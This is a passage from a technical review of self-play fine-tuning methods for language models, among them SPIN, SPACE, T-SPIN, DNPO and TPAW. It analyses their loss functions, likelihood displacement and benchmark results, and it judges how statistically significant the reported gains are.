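1. Every successful round makes the model's own responses more like the targets.
2. The more alike they are, the less a pair indicates about how the model should change.
3. Each round starts with the margin at zero and DPO's built-in factor at 0.5 on every pair, however little the pair has to teach.
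4. Once the useful differences cancel out, only random variation in the sampled responses is left, and training on it moves the model in a random direction.

A two-response version of the baker example shows how the signal fades. The target distribution gives the plain response 90% of the time and the counting response 10%. The table gives the expected counts among 1,000 pairs.

| Model's probability of the plain response | Target plain, own counting | Target counting, own plain | Identical |
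|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 80 | 740 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 820 |

The surplus in favour of the plain response falls from 400 pairs to 100 and then to zero. In the last row, chance typically produces a surplus of about 13 pairs in either direction, so the update is noise. This noise doesn't accumulate freely, because if it moves the model to 0.95, the expected counts become 45 and 95, and the next round pushes the model back.

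At the start of a SPIN round, the gradient from the model's own responses averages zero. Those responses add only noise to the first step, which is on average an ordinary SFT step on the target responses, multiplied by β/2. They begin to affect the average update once the model has moved away from the reference. More SFT barely helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so SPIN's advantage probably comes from those later steps.

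*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) make a stronger claim, that any model becomes optimal once the gap between the two kinds of response closes. Both argue from the case where y⁻ and y⁺ are the same text. The margin is then zero for every model and the loss is always log 2, so the claim is correct for such pairs. But a constant loss has no gradient, so training on these pairs doesn't change the model.

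When a model already matches the target distribution, its own response usually differs from the target response, and the loss is then not constant. Because both responses come from the same distribution, either one is equally likely to be the target. A model that creates a margin of 2 in one order has a margin of −2 in the other, with losses of 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 in both orders. The average loss therefore has a single minimum, at the model that already matches the target, as Chen and colleagues' theorem implies.

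The claim would be true if the loss were linear, because margins of 2 and −2 would cancel. It would also be true of the formula that *SPACE* gives for SPIN, which subtracts one response's loss from the other's. But Chen and colleagues use a nonlinear loss and apply it to the margin.

This defence assumes unlimited pairs. With 50,000 fixed pairs, a large model can memorise which response in each pair was the target, reducing its training loss without learning anything general. Noise and memorisation are more plausible causes of instability than a flat objective.

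There is only weak evidence that SPIN's scores fall because the model has matched its targets. In Wang, Sun and colleagues' experiments, SPIN's average over ten tests peaked at 41.14 after three rounds and was 40.62 after five. In the *SPACE* experiments, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.3% to 32.9% in the second round, rose to 40.3% in the third and fell to 34.9% in the fourth. The model is unlikely to have matched its targets early enough to explain the second-round drop.

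Yang, Hua and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of SPIN's responses with those of the targets. After the first round, the distribution for the model's own responses hardly changed between rounds and stayed clearly separate from that of the targets, so SPIN had stalled well before its responses matched them. The researchers attribute this to a margin that is too large, which they say leaves the loss too small to drive learning. But they plot the gap between raw log-probabilities, whereas SPIN's margin subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities and so still starts every round at zero. A weaker version of their explanation could be right. If the responses are easy to tell apart, the margin may grow within a few steps, which would shrink the built-in factor that scales the gradient and slow learning.

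### When both probabilities fall

SPIN's loss, like DPO's, can decrease while the target response becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss decreases.

In self-play, such a fall in the targets' log-probability conflicts with the purpose of the method. The SFT loss is the negative average log-probability of the targets, and it differs from KL(q ‖ π) only by a constant. When the average falls, the KL divergence rises, so the model is moving away from the target distribution by that measure. *SPACE* reports this pattern in SPIN's first round, where the margin widened even though the targets' implicit rewards were falling.

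Wang, Sun and colleagues also found that nearly half of the target responses had a higher implicit reward than the model's own response but a lower probability. This is weaker evidence of drift, because a response the model wrote itself usually starts out more probable than the target. The finding may mean only that training has not yet made the target more probable.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, analyse a single gradient step. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small step on the pair changes those log-probabilities in proportion to

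‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ for the preferred response, and g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² for the rejected one

The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two responses depend on the same parameters. Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The product is then 1.41, so the changes are −0.41 for the preferred response and −2.59 for the rejected one. Both responses become less likely, but the margin still grows. The preferred response can become less likely only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. The preferred response's log probability always gains on the rejected one's. Jian and colleagues say the same of its probability, but if the preferred response starts out much more probable, it can lose more probability in absolute terms.

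Similar responses are particularly risky, according to Razin and colleagues. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the answers that became more likely included "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of responses to unsafe requests in which the preferred one was a refusal. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Since SPIN's pairs become more alike as the model improves, displacement may become more likely, although two responses with almost identical gradients produce hardly any update.

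Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability goes mainly to the output that was already most likely. They tested a small Qwen model on 11 × 12, with correct answers as the preferred responses and incorrect answers as the rejected ones. The model's most likely output gained probability during training even though it was in neither group. Self-play offers some protection against this, because a bad response that gains probability in one round is more likely to appear as the rejected response in the next.

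Two theoretical papers attribute the fault to the loss itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss on a single pair approaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the preferred response's probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to an optimization problem that penalizes departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. The best solutions to that problem reduce each of those responses to at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

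*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) does not treat displacement as a fault. It argues that preferred responses often lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, and that learning a complex preference flattens those peaks. *DPO-Shift* (2025), however, found that preferred responses also lose probability on test data, and says this could harm generalisation. The flattening argument is weaker for SPIN, because SPIN's targets usually come from another source and its stated goal is to reproduce their distribution.

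An SFT term on the preferred response directly pushes up that response's probability, but its weight is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the probability up at least ten times as strongly as the preference loss does. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term. The weight α that Li, Zhou and colleagues put on the target's implicit reward can also strengthen the upward push.

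### Scoring each response separately

SPACE, short for Self-Play via Noise Contrastive Estimation, replaces the comparison with two separate classifications. With one synthetic response per target, and β fixed at 1, its loss is

log(1 + exp(−r̂(x,y⁺))) + log(1 + exp(r̂(x,y⁻)))

Here r̂ is again the implicit reward relative to the previous round's model. The first part decreases only if the target response's own reward rises, and the second only if the synthetic response's reward falls. If the two responses are identical, the sum is smallest at a reward of zero, so the loss discourages the model from changing that response's probability from the previous round.

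At the start of a round, SPACE and SPIN with β = 1 have the same gradient because every factor is 0.5. Their gradients diverge as the rewards change. If the target's reward has fallen to −1 and the synthetic response's to −3, SPIN gives both pushes a factor of 0.12, based on the margin of 2 between the rewards. SPACE gives the upward push on the target a factor of 0.73 and the downward push on the synthetic response a factor of 0.05, so most of its update goes toward raising the target's reward again.

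*SPACE* proves that the loss is lowest when the model matches the target distribution, and that a model that reaches this point stays there. SPIN with β = 1 has the same optimum in theory, so the practical difference between the two methods is how training reaches it.

### Comparing with the first model's responses

Triplet-based Self-Play Fine-Tuning (T-SPIN), from Wang, Sun and colleagues, adds a third response to each prompt, y₀, which the model wrote before any self-play. It also drops the reference model. With ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the loss is

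ℓ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)) + 0.1 · ℓ(log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y₀|x))

The second term trains the model to favor its latest responses over its first ones, which provides a training signal even when the latest responses are close to the targets. Without a reference model, the loss compares the same log-probabilities that determine what the model generates.

Without the reference, a model that matches the target distribution no longer stays there. In the two-response baker example, such a model gives the plain response a probability of 0.9 and the counting response 0.1. Pairs with a plain target and a counting response make up 9% of the data, and so do the reverse pairs. Under SPIN, their effects cancel. Under T-SPIN's first term, the factor is 0.1 on pairs that favour the plain response, because it is already nine times as likely as the other, and 0.9 on pairs that favour the counting response.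 The model therefore moves away from the target, towards equal probabilities. If the first model gave each response a probability of 0.5, the second term has no net effect at this point, so it doesn't correct the drift. The models in the experiments may never have come close enough to the target distribution for this to matter.

The SPACE and T-SPIN papers both trained Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on 50,000 target responses. The table gives SPACE's results on Mistral-7B and T-SPIN's on Zephyr-7B. The averages cover different sets of ten tests, so the scores are comparable only within each model.

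| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN without y₀ | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

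Both remedies improve in every round and finish well ahead of SPIN. SPACE also raised the targets' implicit rewards, which SPIN lowered. This is direct evidence that SPACE counteracts displacement. But its lead on Mistral-7B may exaggerate the benefit, because that model had not gone through SFT and Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for models that had.

The last row separates the effects of T-SPIN's two changes. About 1.2 points of the final 2.9-point lead over SPIN come from dropping the reference model, and about 1.7 from the comparisons with y₀. The version without y₀ also kept improving after the second round, although by the shrinking-margin argument it should have become unstable.

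Two tests, GSM8K and IFEval, account for 4.3 of the 4.9 points that T-SPIN gained on average over the starting model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.9% to 40.7%, and the score on IFEval rose from 2.8% to 31.1%. The starting IFEval score is very low for a model that has already gone through SFT, so part of the gain may come from learning the prompt format. Ordinary SFT on 200,000 targets, four times as many as T-SPIN used, reached an average of 42.0.

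### Is the target response really better?

SPIN, SPACE and T-SPIN all treat the target response as better than the model's own. Yang, Hua and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o-mini score both responses from 0 to 100. In each round, the model's response scored at least as high as the target about 30% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the model's response scored higher.

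Some target responses are plainly bad. One prompt asks for a paraphrase of a sentence, and the target only rewords the request, while the model gives a real explanation. A less clear case is a prompt asking for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. In the target, the responder says it cannot buy or review clothes, while the model invents a positive review of a blue blouse. Yang, Hua and colleagues count the invented review as better. They are right if the user wanted creative writing, but as a factual answer the review is a fabrication.

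In Chen and colleagues' own illustration of SPIN's success, however, the target response is better than the model's. The question is how commuters in Southampton travel. The target includes a disclaimer that it lacks current data, while the model's response before SPIN training gives invented, exact percentages. After one round of SPIN, the model's response includes a similar disclaimer. A judge that favours detail could have reversed this pair and trained the model to keep inventing figures.

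Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization (DNPO) makes whichever response scores higher the preferred one. It also adds trainable noise to the reference model's output on rejected responses, which shrinks the margin and is meant to keep the updates large. DNPO raised the average score on six tests from 58.7% to 61.2%, while SPIN peaked at 59.6% and ended at 58.6%. Relabelling and noise each improved on SPIN when used alone. DNPO's responses also beat SPIN's by 57.5% to 28.1% in direct comparisons, but GPT-4o-mini judged these as well as scoring the training responses, so the result partly measures how well DNPO learned to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. DNPO's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 34.0% to 41.7%. This is some reassurance about honesty, although the test doesn't cover invented personal experiences.

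Relabelling also changes the goal. SPIN aims to reproduce the target distribution, and a poor target response is still a sample from it. The pair is mislabelled only if the goal is quality, and then the method needs a judge, which SPIN was designed to avoid. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, address the same weakness without a judge. SPIN puts no limit on the implicit reward, so training can keep widening the margin on a pair whose target is no better than the model's response. They replace the logistic loss with a linear one and add a penalty on squared rewards. This keeps the optimal reward between fixed limits, so a bad target can still push the model in the wrong direction, but only by a limited amount.

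## Weighting target responses and past checkpoints in self-play

Team-based self-Play with dual Adaptive Weighting (TPAW) addresses two weaknesses of SPIN: target responses can become less likely during training, and the difference between target and synthetic responses shrinks from round to round. Li and colleagues presented the method at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. One of its two weights is the α introduced earlier, which multiplies a target's implicit reward. The other sets how much each of several earlier versions of the model counts as a reference.

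Like SPIN, TPAW needs only prompts with target responses, and it treats the target as the better response without consulting a judge.

### Three checkpoints instead of one

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at the end of a round. SPIN's reference model is the latest checkpoint, which also generates the new synthetic responses. TPAW uses the latest three checkpoints in both roles.

At the start of a round, the newest checkpoint generates one response to each prompt. TPAW pools these with the responses from the previous two checkpoints. With 50,000 prompts, the pool holds 50,000 pairs in the first round, 100,000 in the second and 150,000 from the third on. Older responses keep some contrast in the data when the newest ones resemble the targets. Wang and colleagues designed T-SPIN for the same purpose. It keeps the first model's responses permanently, whereas TPAW drops them in the fourth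 round. The pool extends a practice from Chen and colleagues' original SPIN runs, which carried over the responses from one earlier round.

For each checkpoint π_j, Li and colleagues compute an implicit reward

P_j(x,y) = λ log [π(y|x)/π_j(y|x)]

The constant λ is the one called β in DPO, and it is 0.1 in most of the experiments. In TPAW, β means the weight on a checkpoint. The margin against checkpoint j is m_j = P_j(x,y⁺) − P_j(x,y⁻). TPAW compares every pair with all three checkpoints, whichever of them wrote y⁻, so from the third round each prompt has three pairs and nine margins. The loss for one pair is

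L = Σⱼ β_j · log(1 + exp(−(α_j · P_j(x,y⁺) − P_j(x,y⁻))))

Two of the printed equations have a minus sign in front of the loss, which would train the model to prefer its own responses. The algorithm listing has the correct sign.

The checkpoints are frozen, so they contribute no gradients of their own. For a single pair, the gradient is

−λ · [A · ∇log π(y⁺|x) − B · ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

where B is the β-weighted average of the built-in factors, one per checkpoint, and A is the same average with each factor multiplied by its α. However many checkpoints there are, they influence a pair only through these two numbers.

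### The weight on the target response

The first weight has two possible values:

α_j = η if P_j(x,y⁺) ≤ 0, and 1 otherwise

Li and colleagues set η to 6, so a target response's implicit reward is multiplied by six if the response has become less likely than it was under checkpoint j. The same response can have different weights for different checkpoints. If its log-probability is −100 now and was −99, −101 and −104 under the three checkpoints, α is 6 for the first and 1 for the other two.

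Suppose that, against one checkpoint, the target has an implicit reward of −0.2 and the model's own response has −0.5. Both have become less likely, but the model's response has fallen further, so the margin is 0.3. Without the weight, the built-in factor is σ(−0.3), about 0.43, which is the size of both the upward pull on the target and the downward push on the model's response. With α = 6, the margin becomes 6 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = −0.7, and the factor rises to σ(0.7), about 0.67. The pull on the target is now 6 × 0.67, about 4.0, which is more than nine times as large as before, while the push on the model's response has grown by about half, to 0.67.

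The weight can also be written as a penalty. When P is negative, ηP equals P minus (η−1) times the size of the fall, so in every case

α_j · P_j(x,y⁺) − P_j(x,y⁻) = m_j − (η−1) · max(0, −P_j(x,y⁺))

In the example, the penalty is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which lowers the margin from 0.3 to −0.7. Because the penalty is zero at P = 0 and grows steadily as P falls below 0, the loss stays continuous when α switches, but its slope changes abruptly. Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty of this form, called DPO-Positive, in 2024. Li and colleagues cite that work when discussing the problem of falling probabilities but don't include the method among their baselines.

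At the start of a round, the model and the newest checkpoint are identical, so P is zero for every response and every target gets α = 6 against that checkpoint. The built-in factor is 0.5, so the pull on each target is 3 and the push on each synthetic response is 0.5. The push from the newest checkpoint's own responses averages zero at this point, as in SPIN. The first round has no older responses, so TPAW's first step is on average an ordinary SFT step, six times as large as SPIN's.

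The weight also hinders drops in probability that should happen. In the two-response version of the baker example, the target distribution gives the plain response 90% of the time and the counting response 10%. Suppose the model gives the plain response 70% of the time and has a single checkpoint. A small step towards the target raises the log-probability of the plain response in proportion to 0.3 and lowers that of the counting response in proportion to 0.7. With equal weights, the gain across all the targets is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so training takes the step. With α = 6 on the targets that lose probability, the loss rises to 0.42 and exceeds the gain, so training doesn't take the step. A step in the other direction would produce an even larger net loss, so the model stays at 70%. It would also stay put at any other probability between 60% and 98%. TPAW therefore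 gives up SPIN's theoretical guarantee of reaching the target distribution.

Real datasets usually contain one target per prompt, and a large model can make most of those targets more likely at once. The weight then drops back to 1. In Li and colleagues' fourth round, on both general dialogue and GSM8K, the targets' average implicit reward kept falling and stayed negative without α, but rose and settled above zero with it. This is direct evidence that the weight prevents the fall in target probability, but it doesn't show that responses improve, because plain SFT also raises the targets' probability.

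### The weight on each checkpoint

The second weight is a softmax of the margins with their signs reversed:

β_j = exp(−γ · m_j) / Σₖ exp(−γ · mₖ)

The checkpoint with the smallest margin gets the largest weight. With margins of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, the weights are about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At γ = 0 they would all be one third. TPAW sets any weight below 0.01 to zero and rescales the others. At γ = 0.5, a checkpoint's weight falls that low only if its margin is about eight or nine above the smallest.

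Li and colleagues want the newest checkpoint to get the most weight. They reason that the model has already trained on comparisons with older checkpoints for one or two rounds and risks overfitting to them, while the comparison with the newest checkpoint is new. The newest checkpoint does tend to get the most weight, because its margin is zero at the start of a round and earlier training has usually pushed the other margins above zero.

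They also describe β as changing dynamically during training, but their formula makes it constant within a round. Each margin is the difference between two terms:

m_j = λ log [π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] − λ log [π_j(y⁺|x)/π_j(y⁻|x)]

The first term contains the current model and is the same for every checkpoint, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is

β_j ∝ [π_j(y⁺|x)/π_j(y⁻|x)]^(γλ)

This depends only on the frozen checkpoints, so a developer could compute every β before the round begins. The weight is largest for the checkpoint that already preferred the target most strongly.

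The exponent γλ determines how uneven the weights are. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.05, and one checkpoint gets twice the weight of another only if its ratio of target to own probability is about a million times larger. Ratios can differ this much because the probability of a whole response is a product over hundreds of tokens. In the fourth round, Li and colleagues raise λ to 5, so the exponent becomes 2.5 and a ratio 1.3 times larger is enough to double the weight. Nearly all the weight for each pair then goes to a single checkpoint.

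This reading assumes that λ is inside the margin, as in the equations. The algorithm listing puts λ outside the logistic function, where it multiplies the whole loss. The RMSProp optimiser, like Adam, would cancel most of that factor, so the fiftyfold increase in round four would have little effect.

Uneven weights can still have only a small effect. For margins of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5, the built-in factors are 0.48, 0.31 and 0.18. Their plain average is 0.32, and their β-weighted average is 0.36. If α is 1 throughout, the weighting makes this pair's update about 10% larger and leaves its direction unchanged.

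### What the weights leave out

Li and colleagues present TPAW partly as a way to make self-training less sensitive to the quality of synthetic data. The first of its two weights depends on how the target's probability has changed, and the second on how strongly each checkpoint preferred the target, so neither measures that quality.

Suppose the model answers the baker's question twice, once correctly reaching 54 in unusual wording and once miscalculating 7 × 12 as 74. If the current model and the checkpoints give these two answers the same probabilities, TPAW gives the two pairs the same α and the same β, and pushes both answers down equally hard. In the GSM8K experiments, the starting model answered about 51% of the test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, roughly half of the responses that TPAW pushed down had the right answer.

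The second weight also sums to one for every pair. It shifts weight between checkpoints, not between examples, so a pair with a doubtful synthetic response has the same total checkpoint weight as any other. The 10% change calculated above comes from combining the weights with the built-in factors and does not depend on the pair's quality.

A self-play method can check its synthetic responses when a program can evaluate them. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) adapts SPIN to spreadsheet formulas and runs each formula the model writes. It drops formulas that fail to run, and it gives formulas equivalent to the target a separate strength setting that rises with their share of the data. But it still treats the equivalent formulas as rejected responses, so the check changes only how hard training pushes against them.

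### Results on general benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, which Chen and colleagues had used for SPIN. They then ran four rounds each of SPIN and TPAW on 50,000 of the same dialogues, keeping only the first exchange of each dialogue. For comparison, they also trained the SFT models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with preference labels.

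The scores are averages over the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Version 1 has six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and grade-school mathematics. Version 2 has six harder tests, including IFEval and difficult competition mathematics.

| Model and tests | SFT | DPO | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 4 | TPAW, round 1 | TPAW, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, version 1 | 56.28 | 58.55 | 57.13 | 57.61 | 57.27 | 57.76 |
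| Qwen, version 2 | 13.40 | 13.50 | 13.88 | 14.14 | 13.87 | 14.64 |
| Llama, version 1 | 63.93 | 64.79 | 64.82 | 64.88 | 65.44 | 65.77 |
| Llama, version 2 | 17.69 | 17.91 | 19.68 | 19.60 | 19.18 | 20.84 |

TPAW scores higher than SFT and SPIN in all four rows and higher than DPO in three, with DPO leading by 0.8 points on Qwen's version 1 tests. Two of TPAW's averages peaked in round three, at 14.82 for Qwen on version 2 and 66.14 for Llama on version 1, then fell slightly in round four.

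With TPAW, Qwen's score on MuSR, a test of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries, was below the SFT model's 6.02 in every round and ended at 4.73. This contradicts the paper's statement that TPAW improves on all twelve tests. Llama's largest gain was on IFEval, from 36.3 to 45.1, which accounts for almost half of its improvement on version 2. SPIN reached 44.0 on the same test, so most of that gain doesn't depend on TPAW's additions.

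The first round is a cleaner test of α because α is the only difference from SPIN in the loss. With only one checkpoint, β is always 1 and the pool is the same as SPIN's. In that round, TPAW's score minus SPIN's was 0.14 and −0.01 points for Qwen, and 0.62 and −0.50 for Llama.

Training settings may explain part of TPAW's lead over SPIN in later rounds. Li and colleagues trained TPAW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for two rounds, then at 10⁻⁷ for Qwen and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama. They say they followed SPIN's official implementation for the baseline. Chen and colleagues' published rates for SPIN were 5 × 10⁻⁷ for two rounds and 10⁻⁷ afterwards. If the baseline used those rates, SPIN trained Llama, the model on which TPAW's lead is largest, at a fifth of TPAW's rate in the last two rounds.

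A similar problem affects the comparison with more SFT. A second pass of SFT over the dialogues lowered Qwen's version 1 average from 56.28 to 55.37, and a third pass left it at 55.48. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation. But the learning rate for Qwen's SFT was 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times TPAW's, and they give no separate rate for the extra passes. Since α makes TPAW resemble SFT at the start of each round, SFT at 10⁻⁶ on the same 50,000 dialogues would be an informative control, but they report no such run.

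TPAW also trained faster than SPIN, at 0.044 steps per second against 0.021. It is faster because it computes the checkpoints' log-probabilities once before training and then removes those models from memory. SPIN could do the same with its single reference model.

### Removing the weights on GSM8K

To measure the effect of each part of TPAW, Li and colleagues trained the Qwen SFT model on GSM8K's training questions with one part removed at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test questions.

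| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.75 | 54.36 | 53.75 | 54.59 |
| TPAW | 54.13 | 55.19 | 56.56 | 56.94 |
| Without α | 54.13 | 56.18 | 55.42 | 55.42 |
| Without β | 54.13 | 55.65 | 56.40 | 55.95 |
| Without either weight | 54.36 | 55.95 | 55.42 | 55.65 |
| One checkpoint only | 53.30 | 55.12 | 55.19 | 55.65 |

The full method has the highest final score, but in round two, removing α raised accuracy by a point, and removing β or both weights also raised it.

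The final scores suggest that nearly all of the benefit comes from using the two weights together. Compared with using neither weight, adding α alone raises the score by 0.30 points and adding β alone lowers it by 0.23, but adding both raises it by 1.29. The paper's reasons for the weights concern separate problems and don't predict this interaction.

The version without either weight still finishes 1.06 points above SPIN, which could be due to the pool of older responses, the extra reference models or the different training settings. The one-checkpoint version doesn't isolate the cause, because from the third round on its dataset is a third as large, so each pass takes a third as many training steps.

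The paper's main text and appendix give different scores for the early rounds. TPAW scores 54.21 in round one and 54.81 in round two in the main text, but 54.13 and 55.19 in the appendix. The SFT model scores 51.25 in the main text and 51.10 in the appendix, and the round-one gains in the main text are consistent with the appendix's value. The scores for rounds three and four agree. The differences are small, but the round-two discrepancy of 0.38 points is larger than the separate effect of either weight in the final round.

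### The choice of settings

Li and colleagues also varied η, with γ fixed at 0.5. An η of 1 is the same as removing α.

| η | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.13 | 56.18 | 55.42 | 55.42 |
| 2 | 54.06 | 54.82 | 54.28 | 54.59 |
| 4 | 54.21 | 55.95 | 55.27 | 55.27 |
| 6 | 54.13 | 55.19 | 56.56 | 56.94 |
| 8 | 54.21 | 56.53 | 56.41 | 56.71 |
| 10 | 54.13 | 56.30 | 56.79 | 56.63 |

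The three largest values of α all finish between 56.6 and 57.0. This is better evidence that α helps than the single comparison with and without it, because chance is less likely to raise the results of three neighbouring settings than of one. But weights of 2 and 4 finish lower than using no weight, and nothing in the method explains why a moderate penalty would hurt when a strong one helps.

The final scores were 55.95 at γ = 0, 55.27 at 0.25, 56.94 at 0.5, 55.95 at 0.75 and 55.57 at 1. Only γ = 0.5 beat equal checkpoint weights. The score also peaked with a team of three checkpoints, at 56.94, compared with 55.34 for two and a little over 55 for four.

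The chosen values, η = 6 and γ = 0.5, gave the highest final scores on the GSM8K test. Li and colleagues mention no separate validation questions. If they chose the settings from these scores, 56.94 is the best of twelve results on the same test and probably overstates how well the method would do on new questions.

### How large the differences are compared with chance

GSM8K's test split has 1,319 problems, according to *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026). TPAW's final score therefore corresponds to 751 correct answers, compared with 731 without α, 738 without β and 734 without either.

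Li and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for each GSM8K score, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of similar questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.9 points, for the difference between two models that answer separate sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, their results tend to be correlated, and across many benchmarks the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. The conventional threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.7 points when the standard error is 1.4.

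| Comparison with TPAW's 56.94 | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Without β | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Without either weight | 1.29 | 0.9 |
| Without α | 1.52 | 1.1 |
| SPIN | 2.35 | 1.7 |
| SFT model | 5.69 | 4.1 |

Only the gain over the SFT model is clearly larger than chance would produce. The rule of thumb may be too strict for models as closely related as these. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the paired answers where possible, which requires the results for each question. A gap of 20 questions would reach the threshold if the two models' results differed on at most about 100 of the 1,319 questions. The paper reporting these scores doesn't give that number.

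The same reasoning applies to the leaderboard averages. If the errors on Qwen's six version 1 tests are independent, the standard error of their average is about 0.5 points. TPAW's 1.5-point gain over SFT is three times that, but its 0.15-point lead over SPIN is negligible. On Llama, TPAW's 0.9-point lead over SPIN would be a little under two standard errors if the errors are similar to Qwen's.

Li and colleagues argue that the improvements are statistically significant because the standard errors are low and don't increase after training. But the standard error of an accuracy score depends only on the accuracy and the number of questions, so it would be about 1.4 points for a lucky run as well.

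None of these figures accounts for variation between training runs, which can differ in data order or sampled responses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, differing only in their random seeds, varied in accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The spread may differ for other models, but it shows why a single run per version is weak evidence.

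Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the first round of their experiments on γ effectively provides five. There is only one checkpoint in that round, so γ has no effect and the runs should be equivalent. Their scores were 54.13, 55.57, 54.13, 54.28 and 55.57, with a range of 1.44 points and a standard deviation of about 0.8. That range is almost as wide as the largest gap in the final ablations, and the twelve final scores from the experiments on η, γ and the number of checkpoints have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The differences between settings may therefore be only ordinary variation between runs, although five runs give just a rough estimate of that variation.

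This explanation doesn't fully account for the round-one scores. They differ by only 0.15 points, or two questions, across the six values of η, even though η directly changes the training in that round. Perhaps those runs shared a random seed and the two runs that scored 55.57 did not.

### Two worked examples and the stated limits

Li and colleagues illustrate the GSM8K results with two problems. In the first, a neighbourhood has 60 dogs, twice as many cats, and twelve fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined. SPIN's model correctly finds 120 cats and 168 rabbits but leaves the cats out of the final sum and answers 228. TPAW's model gives the correct total, 348. In the second, TPAW's model sets up the calculation correctly but writes 252 × 7 as 1,784 instead of 1,764.

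The TPAW paper concludes that the method mainly improves the structure of the reasoning rather than the arithmetic, and that gradients from older checkpoints correct the model when it starts to forget earlier quantities. Two examples can't establish the first claim. The second conflicts with the method's equations, in which older checkpoints only change how strongly training raises the probability of the target response and lowers that of the synthetic response.

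They state narrower limitations. They expect performance to depend on the quality of the SFT dataset, call for tests on more specialised tasks, and suggest that a team of more than three brings in weaker early checkpoints and poorer preference signals. The dependence on the dataset comes from α. If a target response is bad and the model becomes less likely to write it, TPAW multiplies that response's implicit reward by six and pulls the model back towards it.

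## Learning the weights from a small trusted set

The weights described so far come from formulas chosen in advance. A developer can instead collect a small trusted set and search for the weights that produce the model that performs best on it. IWSI also has a trusted set, but uses only the average loss on that set.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, state this as a problem with two levels. Write fᵢ(θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on training example i, and F(θ) for its average loss on the trusted set. The inner level trains the model with given weights w, and the outer level chooses the weights:

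θ*(w) = the θ that minimises Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(θ)

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises F(θ*(w))

An exact solution would need a complete training run for every set of weights tried, and there are as many weights as training examples.

### Looking one step ahead

Ren and colleagues replace the complete run with a single update. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss and g_v the gradient of the trusted loss. Giving example i a small weight ε moves the parameters by −α·ε·gᵢ, where α is the learning rate, and changes the trusted loss by about −α·ε·(gᵢ·g_v). Training on an example therefore lowers the trusted loss if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The weight is

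wᵢ = max(0, gᵢ·g_v) / Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ·g_v)

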